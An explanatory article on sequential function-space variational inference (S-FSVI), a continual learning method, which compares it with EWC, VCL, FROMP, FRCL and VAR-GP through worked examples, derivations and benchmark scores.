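# Tim G. J. Rudner's continual learning method, sequential function-space variational inference

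## Forgetting and the methods that protect weights

Sequential function-space variational inference (S-FSVI) is a method for continual learning, or training one neural network on a series of tasks with full access only to the current task's data. Rudner, Bickford Smith, Feng, Teh and Gal (2022), all at the University of Oxford, introduced it in *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). While the network learns a new task, S-FSVI keeps the network's predictions on a small set of inputs close to what they were before. The best-known earlier methods instead kept the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, close to their old values.

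### Catastrophic forgetting

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Suppose a network first learns to tell 0 from 1, and then trains only on images of 2 and 3. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of error on the current images. During the second task, getting worse at 0 and 1 does not raise the loss, because those digits are no longer in the training data. Training therefore changes weights that the first task depended on to suit the second, and accuracy on the first task collapses. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, drew the two losses as landscapes over the weights. Training on task 2 moves the weights to a point where the loss is low for task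 2 but high for task 1, although another point has low loss for both. A continual learning method has to find that other point without the old data.

Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) showed in *Three scenarios for continual learning* that how bad forgetting looks depends on the test. They used split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five pairs, each a separate task. In a multi-head test, each pair has its own output layer, or head, and a task label picks the head at test time. Shown a 0, the network only has to choose between 0 and 1, so guessing scores 50%. In a single-head test, all tasks share one output layer and the network gets no task label, so it usually has to choose among all ten digits. After the fifth task, a network with no protection averaged 87.2% in the multi-head test and 19.9% in the ten-way single-head test. A network that recognised 8 and 9, the last pair, and labelled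 every other digit as one of those two would score almost exactly 19.9%. The same network trained on all the digits together reached 97.9%. In a milder single-head test, which asks only whether a digit is the first or second of its pair (in effect, even or odd), the unprotected network scored 59.2%.

Forgetting is only part of what makes the ten-way test hard. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, gives the example of a network that learns to tell 1 from 2 and later 7 from 8. It never trains on a 1 and a 7 together, but a single-head test requires it to distinguish them. When the task label is known, each task can have its own network, and *Three types of incremental learning* points out that there is then no forgetting.

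### Bayes' rule across tasks

Bayes' rule seems to offer a way of doing without the old data. Treat the weights θ as unknown, and describe belief about them with a probability distribution: the prior before seeing data, the posterior after. If D_t is the dataset of task t, and the datasets are independent of one another once the weights are fixed, then

$$p(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_t) \;\propto\; p(D_t \mid \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_{t-1}).$$

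The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which measures how well the weights θ explain the new data. The second is the posterior after task t−1, which serves as the prior for task t. The old datasets affect the result only through this second factor, so a learner that keeps it can delete the old data and still reach the same posterior as training on all the data at once, regardless of the order of the tasks.

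Nobody can compute this posterior for a neural network. Normalizing it means dividing by an integral over every possible setting of the weights. The network that van de Ven and Tolias used for split MNIST, with two hidden layers of 400 units, has about 478,000 weights, and the likelihood is a complicated nonlinear function of them. The integral has no formula, and trying just two values for each weight would take 2 to the power 478,000 evaluations. The exact posterior also has no compact description that one could save and reload for the next task.

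Approximate methods therefore pick a simple family of distributions, nearly always Gaussians, and look for the member that best stands in for the posterior. Variational inference makes the choice by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the distribution it settles on is the variational distribution, q. The KL divergence from q to another distribution p is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\log q(\theta) - \log p(\theta)\right].$$

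The KL divergence from q to p is the average, over weights drawn from q, of their log probability under q minus their log probability under p. It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and large when q favours weights that are very improbable under p. Swapping q and p generally changes the value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used a cruder stand-in, which needs no variational inference. (The journal version appeared in 2017, the year that later papers cite.) Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), begins with ordinary training on task A, which ends at weights θ_old. While the data of task A are still available, it estimates how much each weight matters to that task, using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

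$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta_{\text{old}}}$$

Take an image x from task A, draw a label y from the network's own predicted probabilities, measure how fast the log-probability of that label changes as weight i moves, square it, and average over images and labels. A weight whose movement barely alters the predictions gets an F_i near zero. Training on task B then minimises

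$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{i,\text{old}})^2,$$

where L_B is the loss on task B alone and λ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring on each weight, stiffer where the weight mattered more to task A. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.2 adds 2 to the loss if F_i is 100, and 0.02 if F_i is 1.

The Laplace approximation connects the penalty to Bayes' rule. It replaces the posterior after task A with a Gaussian centred on θ_old, whose precision (one over the variance) for weight i is F_i. The logarithm of this Gaussian is a quadratic, which gives the penalty. Keeping only the diagonal of the matrix discards every interaction between weights, including cases where one weight could safely change if another changed to compensate.

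Unequal stiffness is essential. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared three methods on permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. Plain gradient descent began to forget the first task as soon as training on the second started. Equally stiff springs on all weights preserved the first task much better, but left the network too little freedom to learn the second properly. With stiffness set by the Fisher information, the network learned the second task and kept the first. For a third task, the original version can add another set of springs, anchored at the weights reached after the second. Ferenc Huszár later pointed out that Bayes' rule implies only one set, anchored at the latest weights, with stiffness summed over all earlier tasks. This variant is called online EWC.

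In practice, EWC is sensitive to the choice of λ and to how the Fisher information is computed. On multi-head split MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias needed values of λ several orders of magnitude above the usual range. Their explanation is that telling two digits apart is so easy that the gradients, and therefore F_i, have almost vanished by the end of each task. According to van de Ven's *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), popular software libraries add up the gradients of a whole batch of examples before squaring, which lets opposite gradients cancel. On a task sequence built from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this shortcut lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points compared with the exact calculation. It also shifts the best λ by orders of magnitude, so a value copied from another paper may be useless. No setting improved EWC in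 the ten-way single-head test, where it scored 20%, the same as no protection.

Synaptic intelligence (SI), from Zenke and colleagues, keeps the quadratic penalty but measures each weight's importance during training. It adds up how much the weight's movement reduced the loss, then divides by the square of the distance the weight moved.

### Variational continual learning

EWC trains a single setting of the weights and attaches a Gaussian to it afterwards. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, trained the Gaussian itself. In variational continual learning (VCL) every weight has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, independent of all the others, and for task t the method adjusts them to maximise

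$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_t}\left[\log p(D_t \mid \theta)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}).$$

The first term, the expected log-likelihood, is higher when the weights predict the new labels well, and the method estimates it by sampling weights from q_t. The second term penalizes moving away from the previous task's distribution, and it has an exact formula for Gaussians. The method has no λ to tune, and at test time it averages predictions over many draws of the weights.

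Each step is still an approximation, and errors can accumulate from task to task. To reduce them, Nguyen and colleagues set aside a coreset, a few stored examples from each task (40 per task on split MNIST, 200 on permuted MNIST), chosen either at random or to cover the input space. They leave these examples out of the main training and train q_t on them just before prediction. The next task starts from q_t as it was before this extra training, so the stored examples don't affect how the network learns that task. S-FSVI uses its stored examples during the main training.

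For Gaussians with independent weights, the KL term contains the sum

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(\mu_i - \mu_{i,\text{old}})^2}{\sigma_{i,\text{old}}^2},$$

which is the EWC penalty with 1/σ² in the place of λF_i. A weight with an old standard deviation of 0.1 pays 2 for a move of 0.2, and one with a standard deviation of 1 pays 0.02, the same figures as in the EWC example. Both methods pull weights towards their old values. EWC scales the pull by importance, VCL by how certain the old distribution was.

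Loo, Swaroop and Turner (2020), in *Generalized Variational Continual Learning*, made the connection exact by multiplying the KL term by a factor β. At β = 1 the method is VCL. As β shrinks towards zero, q_t narrows to a point and its precision grows in proportion to 1/β; the β in front cancels that growth, and what survives is the quadratic penalty of online EWC. (Strictly, the curvature of the loss appears in place of the Fisher information, but the two coincide when the training loss is near zero.)

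The KL term can also lead VCL to switch off most of a network's hidden units, because weights that stay at the prior incur no penalty. In the split MNIST networks of *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019), VCL kept only one of 200 hidden units active per task. That paper treats this sparing use of units as possibly useful. Loo and colleagues call it pathological, because a unit that shuts off during one task stays off for all later ones, which wastes capacity.

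EWC, SI and VCL all assume that staying near the old weights preserves the old predictions. Rudner and colleagues object that weights are only a proxy for predictions. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged but can produce an enormous penalty. A small change in the weights can also alter the predictions a great deal. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had seen an advantage in having many equivalent weight settings, because one that solves task B would probably lie close to θ_old.

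### Would a better posterior over weights be enough?

Another possible explanation is that weights are the right thing to protect, but the Gaussian approximations are too crude. Kessler, Cobb, Rudner and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*. Instead of fitting a Gaussian, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which explores the posterior by simulating a particle moving through the space of weights, and which samples from the true posterior if it runs long enough. HMC takes a lot of computation, so they used a tiny problem with five binary classification tasks on points in a plane. The network had two layers, 10 hidden units and one output layer shared by all tasks. For each task they ran 20 chains, discarded the first 1,000 steps of each and sampled for 10,000 more. They then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and used it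 as the prior for the next task. They repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds.

The same network reached 100% test accuracy when trained on all five tasks at once, so weights that solve every task exist, but it forgot earlier tasks when trained on one at a time. HMC was not noticeably better than single-head VCL and was clearly worse than multi-head VCL. Kessler and colleagues infer that the separate heads, not the inherited posterior, account for what VCL retains. Results were similar on a second toy dataset.

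The experiment only approximates exact updating, because HMC produces samples and the next application of Bayes' rule needs a density. The chains passed the usual convergence checks, and networks drawn from the mixture did as well on the current task as the HMC samples. But Kessler and colleagues attribute the failure to the mixture, which they say removes probability from regions of weight space that matter for the next task. Normalising flows, a more flexible kind of density model, were too unstable to use. The experiment therefore shows that even with ten hidden units, the posterior over weights was too complex to pass on with the tools they tried, rather than that Bayes' rule itself fails.

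Their other argument uses a model with one unknown, a mean, whose posterior can be computed exactly. The 110 observations from the first task scatter around −1, and the 110 from the second scatter around +1. The estimate settles near −1, then climbs and finishes near 0, which is wrong for both tasks. With 20 observations from the first task and 200 from the second, it finishes at about 0.8. Kessler and colleagues describe this as forgetting under exact inference, caused by a misspecified model, one that cannot represent all the tasks together. Processing all the observations at once would give the same answer, because no single mean can equal both −1 and +1.

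The HMC result applies less to S-FSVI than to EWC or VCL. S-FSVI compares old and new predictions at chosen inputs, so it depends less on accurately approximating the posterior over half a million weights. Consistent with this, Kessler and colleagues report single-head split MNIST scores of 92.9% for S-FSVI and 53.0%, with a wide spread between runs, for VCL with a coreset of the same size. But S-FSVI still generates its predictions from a Gaussian over weights and uses the approximation from one task as the prior for the next, so errors can accumulate there too. The argument about misspecification applies in full, since a network that cannot represent all the tasks will fail in function space as well as in weight space. Kessler and colleagues also remark that recent Bayesian methods have relied on separate heads or stored examples to prevent forgetting, rather than on better inference over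 weights, and S-FSVI does store examples.

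## How S-FSVI carries predictions from task to task

### The same function from different weights

The model f(x) = w₁w₂x shows why weights are only a proxy for predictions. Suppose the weights are (2, 1) after task 1, and training on task 2 moves them to (1, 2). The function is still 2x, so the model has forgotten nothing.

Both EWC and VCL penalise the move anyway. If x = 1 is the only old input and the labels have Gaussian noise of variance 1, the Fisher information of each weight is the squared slope of the output with respect to that weight, which is 1 for w₁ and 4 for w₂. Each weight moved by 1, so with λ = 1 the EWC penalty is ½(1 + 4) = 2.5. In VCL, if each weight has variance 0.1 before and after, the KL divergence is ½(1/0.1 + 1/0.1) = 10. But the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions is 0, because multiplying the two random weights gives the same result in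 either order.

If the weights instead move from (2, 1) to (2.3, 1.3), the output at x = 1 jumps from 2 to 2.99. This is forgetting, yet the EWC penalty is only 0.225 and the VCL penalty 0.9, each 9% of what the same method imposed on the harmless swap. EWC goes wrong partly because it keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. With the full matrix, the penalty for the swap would be 0.5, which is still not zero because the matrix describes the function only near (2, 1).

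Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, found a related mismatch in trained networks. They treated a network's outputs on old-task images as one long vector and computed the ten directions in which small changes to the weights move that vector most. They then trained the network on a new task from split MNIST, with a single output layer. Without protection, the squared drift of the old outputs was about 177,000 inside those ten directions and 5,000 outside them. EWC roughly halved both figures, to 85,000 and 2,800. A penalty directly on the outputs along the ten directions cut the drift inside them to 25.

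EWC had stiffened the right weights, as the rank correlation between a weight's Fisher information and its influence on the ten directions was 0.996. Hidekel and Raviv blame the form of the penalty. Stiffening weights one at a time slows each of them down, but it cannot force their combined effect on a particular output to be zero. In a related test with digits 0–4 as the old task and 5–9 as the new one, the EWC network classified 84.4% of old digits correctly when its options were limited to old digits, but labelled 98.7% of them as new digits when given all ten options.

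These results apply mainly to networks whose tasks share an output layer. When each task had its own output layer, EWC's accuracy on split CIFAR-10 rose from below 20% to 88.4% in the same paper. The theory behind the ten directions is exact only for models that are linear in their trainable weights and trained with squared error. Hidekel and Raviv did not test S-FSVI itself.

### From a distribution over weights to one over outputs

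S-FSVI adapts a general method that Rudner, Chen and Gal developed to get reliable uncertainty estimates from ordinary training on a single dataset. Workshop versions appeared in 2021, and Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2022) presented the method at NeurIPS as *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. The continual learning version, then called C-FSVI, also began as a 2021 workshop paper, *Continual Learning via Function-Space Variational Inference*. C-FSVI already matched the new distribution over functions to the one from earlier tasks, and the paper claimed that this did not require carefully selected stored examples.

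Like VCL, S-FSVI gives each weight its own Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Each draw of the weights gives a slightly different function, so the Gaussians over weights induce a distribution over functions. For any fixed image, the network's output is therefore random. This output is easy to sample, but the KL divergence requires its probability density, which has no formula because the network is nonlinear.

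The way round this is to linearise the network, which means replacing it with a straight-line approximation around the mean weights:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\mu) + J(x)\,(\theta - \mu).$$

J is the Jacobian, a table with one row per output and one column per weight. Each entry is the slope of that output with respect to that weight, measured at μ. The approximate output is a constant plus a weighted sum of Gaussians, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean f(x; μ) and covariance JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the diagonal matrix of weight variances. For a single output the variance is just

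$$v(x) = \sum_i J_i(x)^2\,\sigma_i^2.$$

An output is uncertain, in other words, when it is sensitive to weights that are themselves uncertain.

In the two-weight model at (2, 1), the Jacobian at x = 1 is (1, 2). With weight variances of 0.1, the formula gives an output variance of 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 0.5, and the true value is 0.51. With weight variances of 1, the formula gives 5, but the true value is 6. Rudner and colleagues likewise say that the general method's approximation improves as the distribution over weights narrows.

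Linearisation can also distort the penalty. For the move to (2.3, 1.3), the linearised KL divergence between old and new outputs is 1.01. The true value cannot exceed 0.9, the KL divergence between the weight distributions, because passing two distributions through the same function never increases the divergence between them. The linearised penalty is therefore at least 12% too high.

S-FSVI uses the linearised network only in the penalty. It uses the original network to fit the new labels and, in the general method, to make predictions at test time. In a related method, Cinquin and Bamler (*Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, 2024) used the linearised network for the fit as well, and found that training became more stable. Lee, Koo and Kim (*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel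 Trajectory Prediction*, 2026) avoided linearisation for a model that predicts ships' paths by solving a differential equation, arguing that slopes computed through a long numerical solution can be unstable.

### The old fit becomes the prior

Bayes' rule works for functions as it does for weights, and the exact posterior is just as impossible to compute. S-FSVI therefore takes as its prior the distribution it fitted on the previous task, q_{t−1}. For task t it looks for the q_t that maximises

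$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t(f)}\left[\log p(y_t \mid f(X_t))\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q_t(f)\,\|\,q_{t-1}(f)\right),$$

where X_t and y_t are the images and labels of the new task. This is VCL's objective with functions in place of weights.

As in VCL, errors carry over from task to task. If the output on an old image drops from 2.0 to 1.5 during training on task 2, training on task 3 penalizes departures from 1.5.

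### Why the comparison uses only some inputs

The KL divergence between two distributions over functions covers every possible input at once. It equals the supremum (the smallest upper bound) of the KL divergences that one gets by comparing outputs on finite sets of inputs. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, worked out when this quantity is finite. It is finite for two distributions over the weights of the same architecture, provided the KL divergence between the weights is finite. But it can be infinite for networks of different widths, and it is infinite between a network and most Gaussian processes. (A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions defined directly through the outputs, with no weights underneath.)

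The KL divergence between a model and a Gaussian process can be infinite, even when the model has only one weight, as in f(x) = wx. At x = 1 alone, the model's output and the process's output both follow ordinary bell curves, and the KL divergence between them is finite. But the model's output at x = 2 is always exactly twice its output at x = 1, so when both points are included, all of the model's probability lies on a single line in the plane of possible output pairs. A typical Gaussian process spreads its probability over the whole plane and gives that line a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

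A larger network can match the process on more inputs, but a linearised network cannot match it once the inputs outnumber the weights. A comparison on 40 images can therefore give a sensible finite value even when the KL divergence over all inputs is infinite. However, Burt and colleagues also point out that an objective evaluated at finitely many points can stay finite and still overfit.

S-FSVI avoids the infinity in principle because its old and new distributions come from the same architecture, though this protection is weaker in practice. Cinquin and Bamler note that rounding errors in the general method can leave the two distributions on slightly different sets of functions, which makes training unstable. The general method counters this with jitter, a small amount of added noise.

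In principle, computing S-FSVI's KL divergence penalty requires a search over all finite sets of inputs, which is infeasible for images. The general method draws several random sets and takes the largest KL divergence among them, an estimate that Rudner and colleagues call crude. S-FSVI instead evaluates the penalty on one set of context points, mostly images stored from earlier tasks, where forgetting would do the most damage. The KL divergence on any finite set is at most the KL divergence over all inputs, so the penalty can underestimate the full divergence, and predictions far from every context point can change without being penalized.

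### The simplified objective

Even at a few dozen context points, the full calculation needs a covariance matrix across all the points for each output, and it has to invert that matrix. The work grows with the cube of the number of points. Rudner and colleagues therefore drop the covariances between outputs and between context points, and keep only the variances. What remains is a sum of KL divergences between pairs of one-dimensional Gaussians:

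$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p\left(y_B \mid f(X_B;\theta^{(s)})\right) - \sum_{j,k}\frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{v^{\text{old}}_{jk}}{v^{\text{new}}_{jk}} + \frac{v^{\text{new}}_{jk}}{v^{\text{old}}_{jk}} - 1 + \frac{(m^{\text{new}}_{jk}-m^{\text{old}}_{jk})^2}{v^{\text{old}}_{jk}}\right)$$

The first part measures how well the network predicts the labels y_B of a small batch of new images X_B, averaged over S random draws of the weights. The second part is a sum over every context point j and output k, where m is the output at the mean weights and v is the variance from the linearised network, both computed for the old distribution and for the new one.

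The squared difference penalises a change in the prediction, and dividing by the old variance makes the penalty larger where the old prediction was more confident. Suppose the old mean at some context point is 2.0 and the new mean is 1.5. If both variances are 0.25, the KL divergence is ½ × 0.25/0.25 = 0.5. If both are 1.0, the same change in the mean gives a KL divergence of 0.125, a quarter as large.

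The other three terms compare the old and new variances and cancel out when the two are equal. If the old variance is 0.25, these terms add up to 0.81 when the variance rises to 1.0, but only 0.32 when it falls to 0.0625. They therefore penalize a loss of certainty about an old image more than a gain by the same factor.

Dropping covariances discards information about which predictions vary together. Suppose two similar images of a 0 have old outputs with variance 0.25 each and a correlation of 0.9. If both outputs fall by 0.5, the full formula gives a penalty of only 0.53, because correlated outputs are expected to move together. If one rises by 0.5 and the other falls by 0.5, which the correlation makes unlikely, the penalty is 10. The simplified formula gives 1.0 in both cases.

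A classifier outputs raw scores, which a further step turns into probabilities. S-FSVI penalises adding the same amount to every score, even though this leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raw scores are therefore an imperfect proxy for predictions, though a much closer one than weights.

The objective has no explicit λ, but the number of context points and the batch size play a similar role. Each extra context point adds to the penalty. The formula as written does not scale the batch up to the size of the full dataset, so the batch size also affects how much the old tasks count.

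### Two tasks from start to finish

On multi-head split MNIST, Rudner and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, which has roughly 270,000 weights. Training adjusts a mean and a variance for each weight.

For task 1, telling 0 from 1, there is no earlier network to match, so the prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and a variance of 0.001, chosen from six candidates by accuracy on held-out data. There are no stored images either, so the 40 context points are noise, with every pixel drawn at random between 0 and 1. The penalty pulls the network's scores on this noise towards zero, where the two digits are equally likely. Each training step takes a batch of 128 images, draws five sets of weights to estimate the fit, computes the penalty at the context points, and adjusts the means and variances of the weights. Training runs for 60 passes through the data.

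When task 1 ends, the learner saves the means and variances of all the weights, along with 40 randomly chosen training images, and can delete the rest of the data. The penalty doesn't need the labels of the stored images because it compares the new network with the old one. It therefore also discourages the new network from correcting the old one's mistakes, such as classifying a stored 0 as a 1.

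In task 2, the model learns to tell 2s from 3s. The saved distribution stays frozen while training adjusts a second one. At each step, the new distribution predicts the labels of a batch of 2s and 3s, and both distributions produce a mean and a variance for the stored images of 0s and 1s. Suppose an update would lower the score on a stored 0 from 2.0 to 1.5, at a variance of 0.25. This change adds a penalty of 0.5, so the update is worthwhile only if it improves the log-likelihood of the new labels by more than 0.5. The weights can change by any amount as long as the outputs on the stored images stay the same.

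After task 2, the learner replaces the saved distribution with the new one, so it never keeps more than one old network. It also adds 40 images of 2s and 3s to the store. For task 3, it draws its 40 context points at random from the stored images of both earlier tasks.

Context points can also come from outside the store. In a demonstration with points on a plane, Rudner and colleagues mixed 20 stored points from each earlier task with random points scattered over the whole area, 30 for each task so far. The random points kept the network's predictions uncertain in regions where it had no training data, which made it easier to learn later tasks with data in those regions.

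Time and memory grow linearly with the number of context points and with the number of weights. The number of context points per step need not keep growing with the number of tasks. On a sequence of 50 tasks, Rudner and colleagues capped it at 25 after the 25th task to save memory, although the store of images kept growing. For networks with many millions of weights, the Jacobian itself becomes demanding to compute, so the general method applies the variance formula only to the last layer and uses a single random draw of the weights in all earlier layers. This takes less computation but introduces a bias, which shrinks as the variances of those earlier weights get smaller.

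## The methods it was compared with and the results

Some methods before S-FSVI also compared old and new predictions at stored inputs. Rudner and colleagues tested S-FSVI against three other function-space methods, FROMP, FRCL and VAR-GP, and against the weight-space methods EWC, SI and VCL. The function-space comparisons are a better test of what S-FSVI itself adds, because beating EWC suggests only that protecting predictions helps.

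### FROMP

FROMP, short for functional regularisation of memorable past, comes from Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*. It trains an ordinary network with one value per weight. When a task ends, a Laplace approximation, the device behind EWC, puts a Gaussian around the trained weights. Linearising the network turns this Gaussian into a covariance matrix K for the outputs on the stored images. Training on task t then minimises

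$$L_t(w) + \frac{\tau}{2}\sum_{s<t}\left(m_s(w)-m_s^{\text{old}}\right)^{\top}K_s^{-1}\left(m_s(w)-m_s^{\text{old}}\right),$$

where L_t is the loss on the new task, m_s lists the outputs on the stored images of task s, and τ sets how much the old tasks count.

This is the squared-difference part of the S-FSVI penalty. In the earlier example, where an output with variance 0.25 falls from 2.0 to 1.5, FROMP with τ = 1 gives the same penalty of 0.5. But if the variance also rises to 1.0, only the S-FSVI penalty grows, because FROMP has no new variance to compare with the old one. Proposition 2 in the S-FSVI paper states formally that, with a Laplace approximation as the prior, removing the variance terms from the S-FSVI objective leaves the FROMP objective. Rudner and colleagues see the missing terms as a shortcoming because FROMP must use the variances from the Laplace approximation and cannot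 train them.

FROMP matches the simplified S-FSVI objective less closely than the proposition suggests. In classification, FROMP compares predicted probabilities, whereas the proposition uses raw scores; in regression, the two are the same. FROMP also keeps the covariances between stored images from the same task, which the simplified objective drops. Any of these differences, not only the trained variances, could therefore explain a gap in accuracy between FROMP and S-FSVI.

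FROMP is also more selective about which images it stores. In a two-class task, it keeps those with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This value is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so FROMP favors images near the decision boundary. On split CIFAR with 10 stored images per task, Pan and colleagues reached 70% accuracy with this method and 45% with randomly chosen images. The advantage shrank when more images were stored.

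They also tested what the covariance matrix contributes by replacing it with the identity, which weights every output equally. On permuted MNIST with randomly chosen images, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 87.9%. With carefully chosen images, it fell only from 94.9% to 94.6%, and on split CIFAR the matrix made no significant difference.

### FRCL

*Functional Regularisation for Continual Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Titsias, Schwarz and colleagues, 2019) introduced FRCL, a method in which only the last layer of the network is random. The earlier layers have ordinary fixed-value weights θ and turn each image into a list of features. Because the output is a weighted sum of those features, Gaussian weights give exactly Gaussian outputs, and the method needs no linearisation. Each task has its own output weights, so FRCL needs a task label at test time.

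After each task, FRCL stores a few images along with a Gaussian q(u) over the outputs u on those images. For task k it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w_k)}\left[\log p(y_k\mid w_k,\theta)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left(q(w_k)\,\|\,p(w_k)\right)-\sum_{i<k}\mathrm{KL}\left(q(u_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(u_i)\right).$$

Here w_k are the output weights for task k, and p_θ(u_i) is the distribution that the current features give to the outputs of task i before any labels are used. The last sum keeps the features capable of producing the old outputs but does not pull the outputs towards their old values, which Pan and colleagues consider a weakness. FRCL deals with this at test time by recomputing the old output weights from the stored Gaussian and the current features. The mean output on a stored image therefore stays exactly the same, however much the features have changed, and forgetting can only appear on other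 images.

FRCL is closely related to S-FSVI, but it is not simply S-FSVI with fewer random weights. By Proposition 3, the FRCL objective equals the S-FSVI objective for a network with a random last layer, minus the KL divergence between q(w) and its prior. (The main text prints a plus sign before this KL divergence, but the derivation in the appendix subtracts it, as a penalty requires.) This result requires fixing the prior for every task at a standard Gaussian, which removes the step that makes S-FSVI sequential. Rudner and colleagues' version of FRCL also includes a function-space KL term for the current task, which the objective given earlier lacks.

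FRCL's results give some evidence that a function-space penalty makes better use of stored images than ordinary replay, which mixes them back into the training data. In Titsias and colleagues' tests on the Omniglot benchmark, with two stored images per character, a simple replay method scored 57.2% and FRCL scored 81.5%.

### VAR-GP

Kapoor, Karaletsos and Bui (2021), in *Variational Auto-Regressive Gaussian Processes for Continual Learning*, used a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. Their method, VAR-GP, treats images with similar pixels as likely to have similar outputs. For each task, it learns new context points by adjusting the pixels of training images. It also learns a distribution over the outputs at these points that depends on the outputs at all earlier context points. When Kapoor and colleagues removed this dependence between tasks, accuracy on single-head split MNIST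 fell from 90.6% to 78.6%.

The same dependence means VAR-GP has to invert a matrix that covers every context point so far, and the work grows with the cube of their number. At 100 points per task, going from ten tasks to fifty raises the total from 1,000 points to 5,000 and multiplies the work by 125. S-FSVI avoids this by dropping the covariances.

### The scores in 2022

Rudner and colleagues used six image benchmarks. Two are the multi-head and single-head versions of split MNIST, and a third, split Fashion MNIST, has small pictures of clothes instead of digits. Permuted MNIST has ten tasks, each with its own shuffling of the pixels, and one shared output layer. Sequential Omniglot has 50 tasks, each to recognise the handwritten characters of one alphabet, so the number of classes varies. The first task in split CIFAR uses all of CIFAR-10, and the next five each use ten classes from CIFAR-100,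 a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The networks were fully connected for the MNIST-style benchmarks and convolutional for Omniglot and CIFAR.

The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over all tasks after training on the last one, as published in 2022. A dash means the paper gives no score.

| Benchmark | EWC | SI | VCL | FRCL | FROMP | VAR-GP | S-FSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
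| Split MNIST, multi-head | 63.1 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 99.00 | – | 99.54 |
| Split Fashion MNIST, multi-head | – | – | 98.6 | 97.28 | 99.00 | – | 99.19 |
| Permuted MNIST, single-head | 84.0 | 86.0 | 93.0 | 94.3 | 94.90 | 97.20 | 95.76 |
| Split MNIST, single-head | – | – | 32.11 | – | 35.29 | 90.57 | 92.87 |
| Sequential Omniglot, multi-head | 67.32 | – | – | 81.47 | – | – | 83.29 |
| Split CIFAR, multi-head | 71.6 | – | 67.4 | – | 76.2 | – | 77.6 |

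(VCL has a coreset throughout. FRCL's score on permuted MNIST comes from a multi-head network with task labels, an advantage that the other methods in that row did not have.)

S-FSVI has the best score on every benchmark except permuted MNIST, where VAR-GP is ahead by 1.4 points. With a larger network, S-FSVI reached 97.50% on that benchmark, slightly above VAR-GP. S-FSVI leads FROMP, its closest competitor among neural networks, by 0.2 to 1.4 points on four benchmarks and by 57.6 points on single-head split MNIST. The two methods have similar objectives, and Proposition 2 gives no reason to expect a gap that large.

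### Learning new tasks and keeping old ones

An average over tasks cannot show whether a method forgets little or learns new tasks well. For split CIFAR, Rudner and colleagues therefore also report forward and backward transfer. Let R_{j,i} be the accuracy on task i after training on task j, and let R_i^{ind} be the accuracy of a separate network that trains on task i alone. With T tasks,

$$\mathrm{FT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i,i}-R_i^{\text{ind}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{BT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right).$$

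Suppose the network scores 78% on task 3 right after learning it and 76% at the end of the sequence, while a separate network scores 70% on it. Task 3 then contributes +8 to forward transfer and −2 to backward transfer.

| Method | Forward transfer | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.2 | −2.3 |
| VCL | 1.8 | −9.2 |
| FROMP | 6.1 | −2.6 |
| S-FSVI | 7.3 | −2.5 |

EWC forgot no more than S-FSVI, but it learned new tasks only about as well as separate networks would, while S-FSVI did 7.3 points better than separate networks. Five of the six tasks count towards forward transfer, so S-FSVI's 7.1-point lead there is worth about 5.9 points of average accuracy, if the separate networks were equally good. That is almost the whole 6.0-point gap between the two methods. This fits the argument that protecting predictions leaves the weights freer to adapt. VCL forgot more and learned new tasks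 less well, though Pan and colleagues, who ran it, attributed its poor results to the difficulty of training this kind of random-weight network with convolutional layers.

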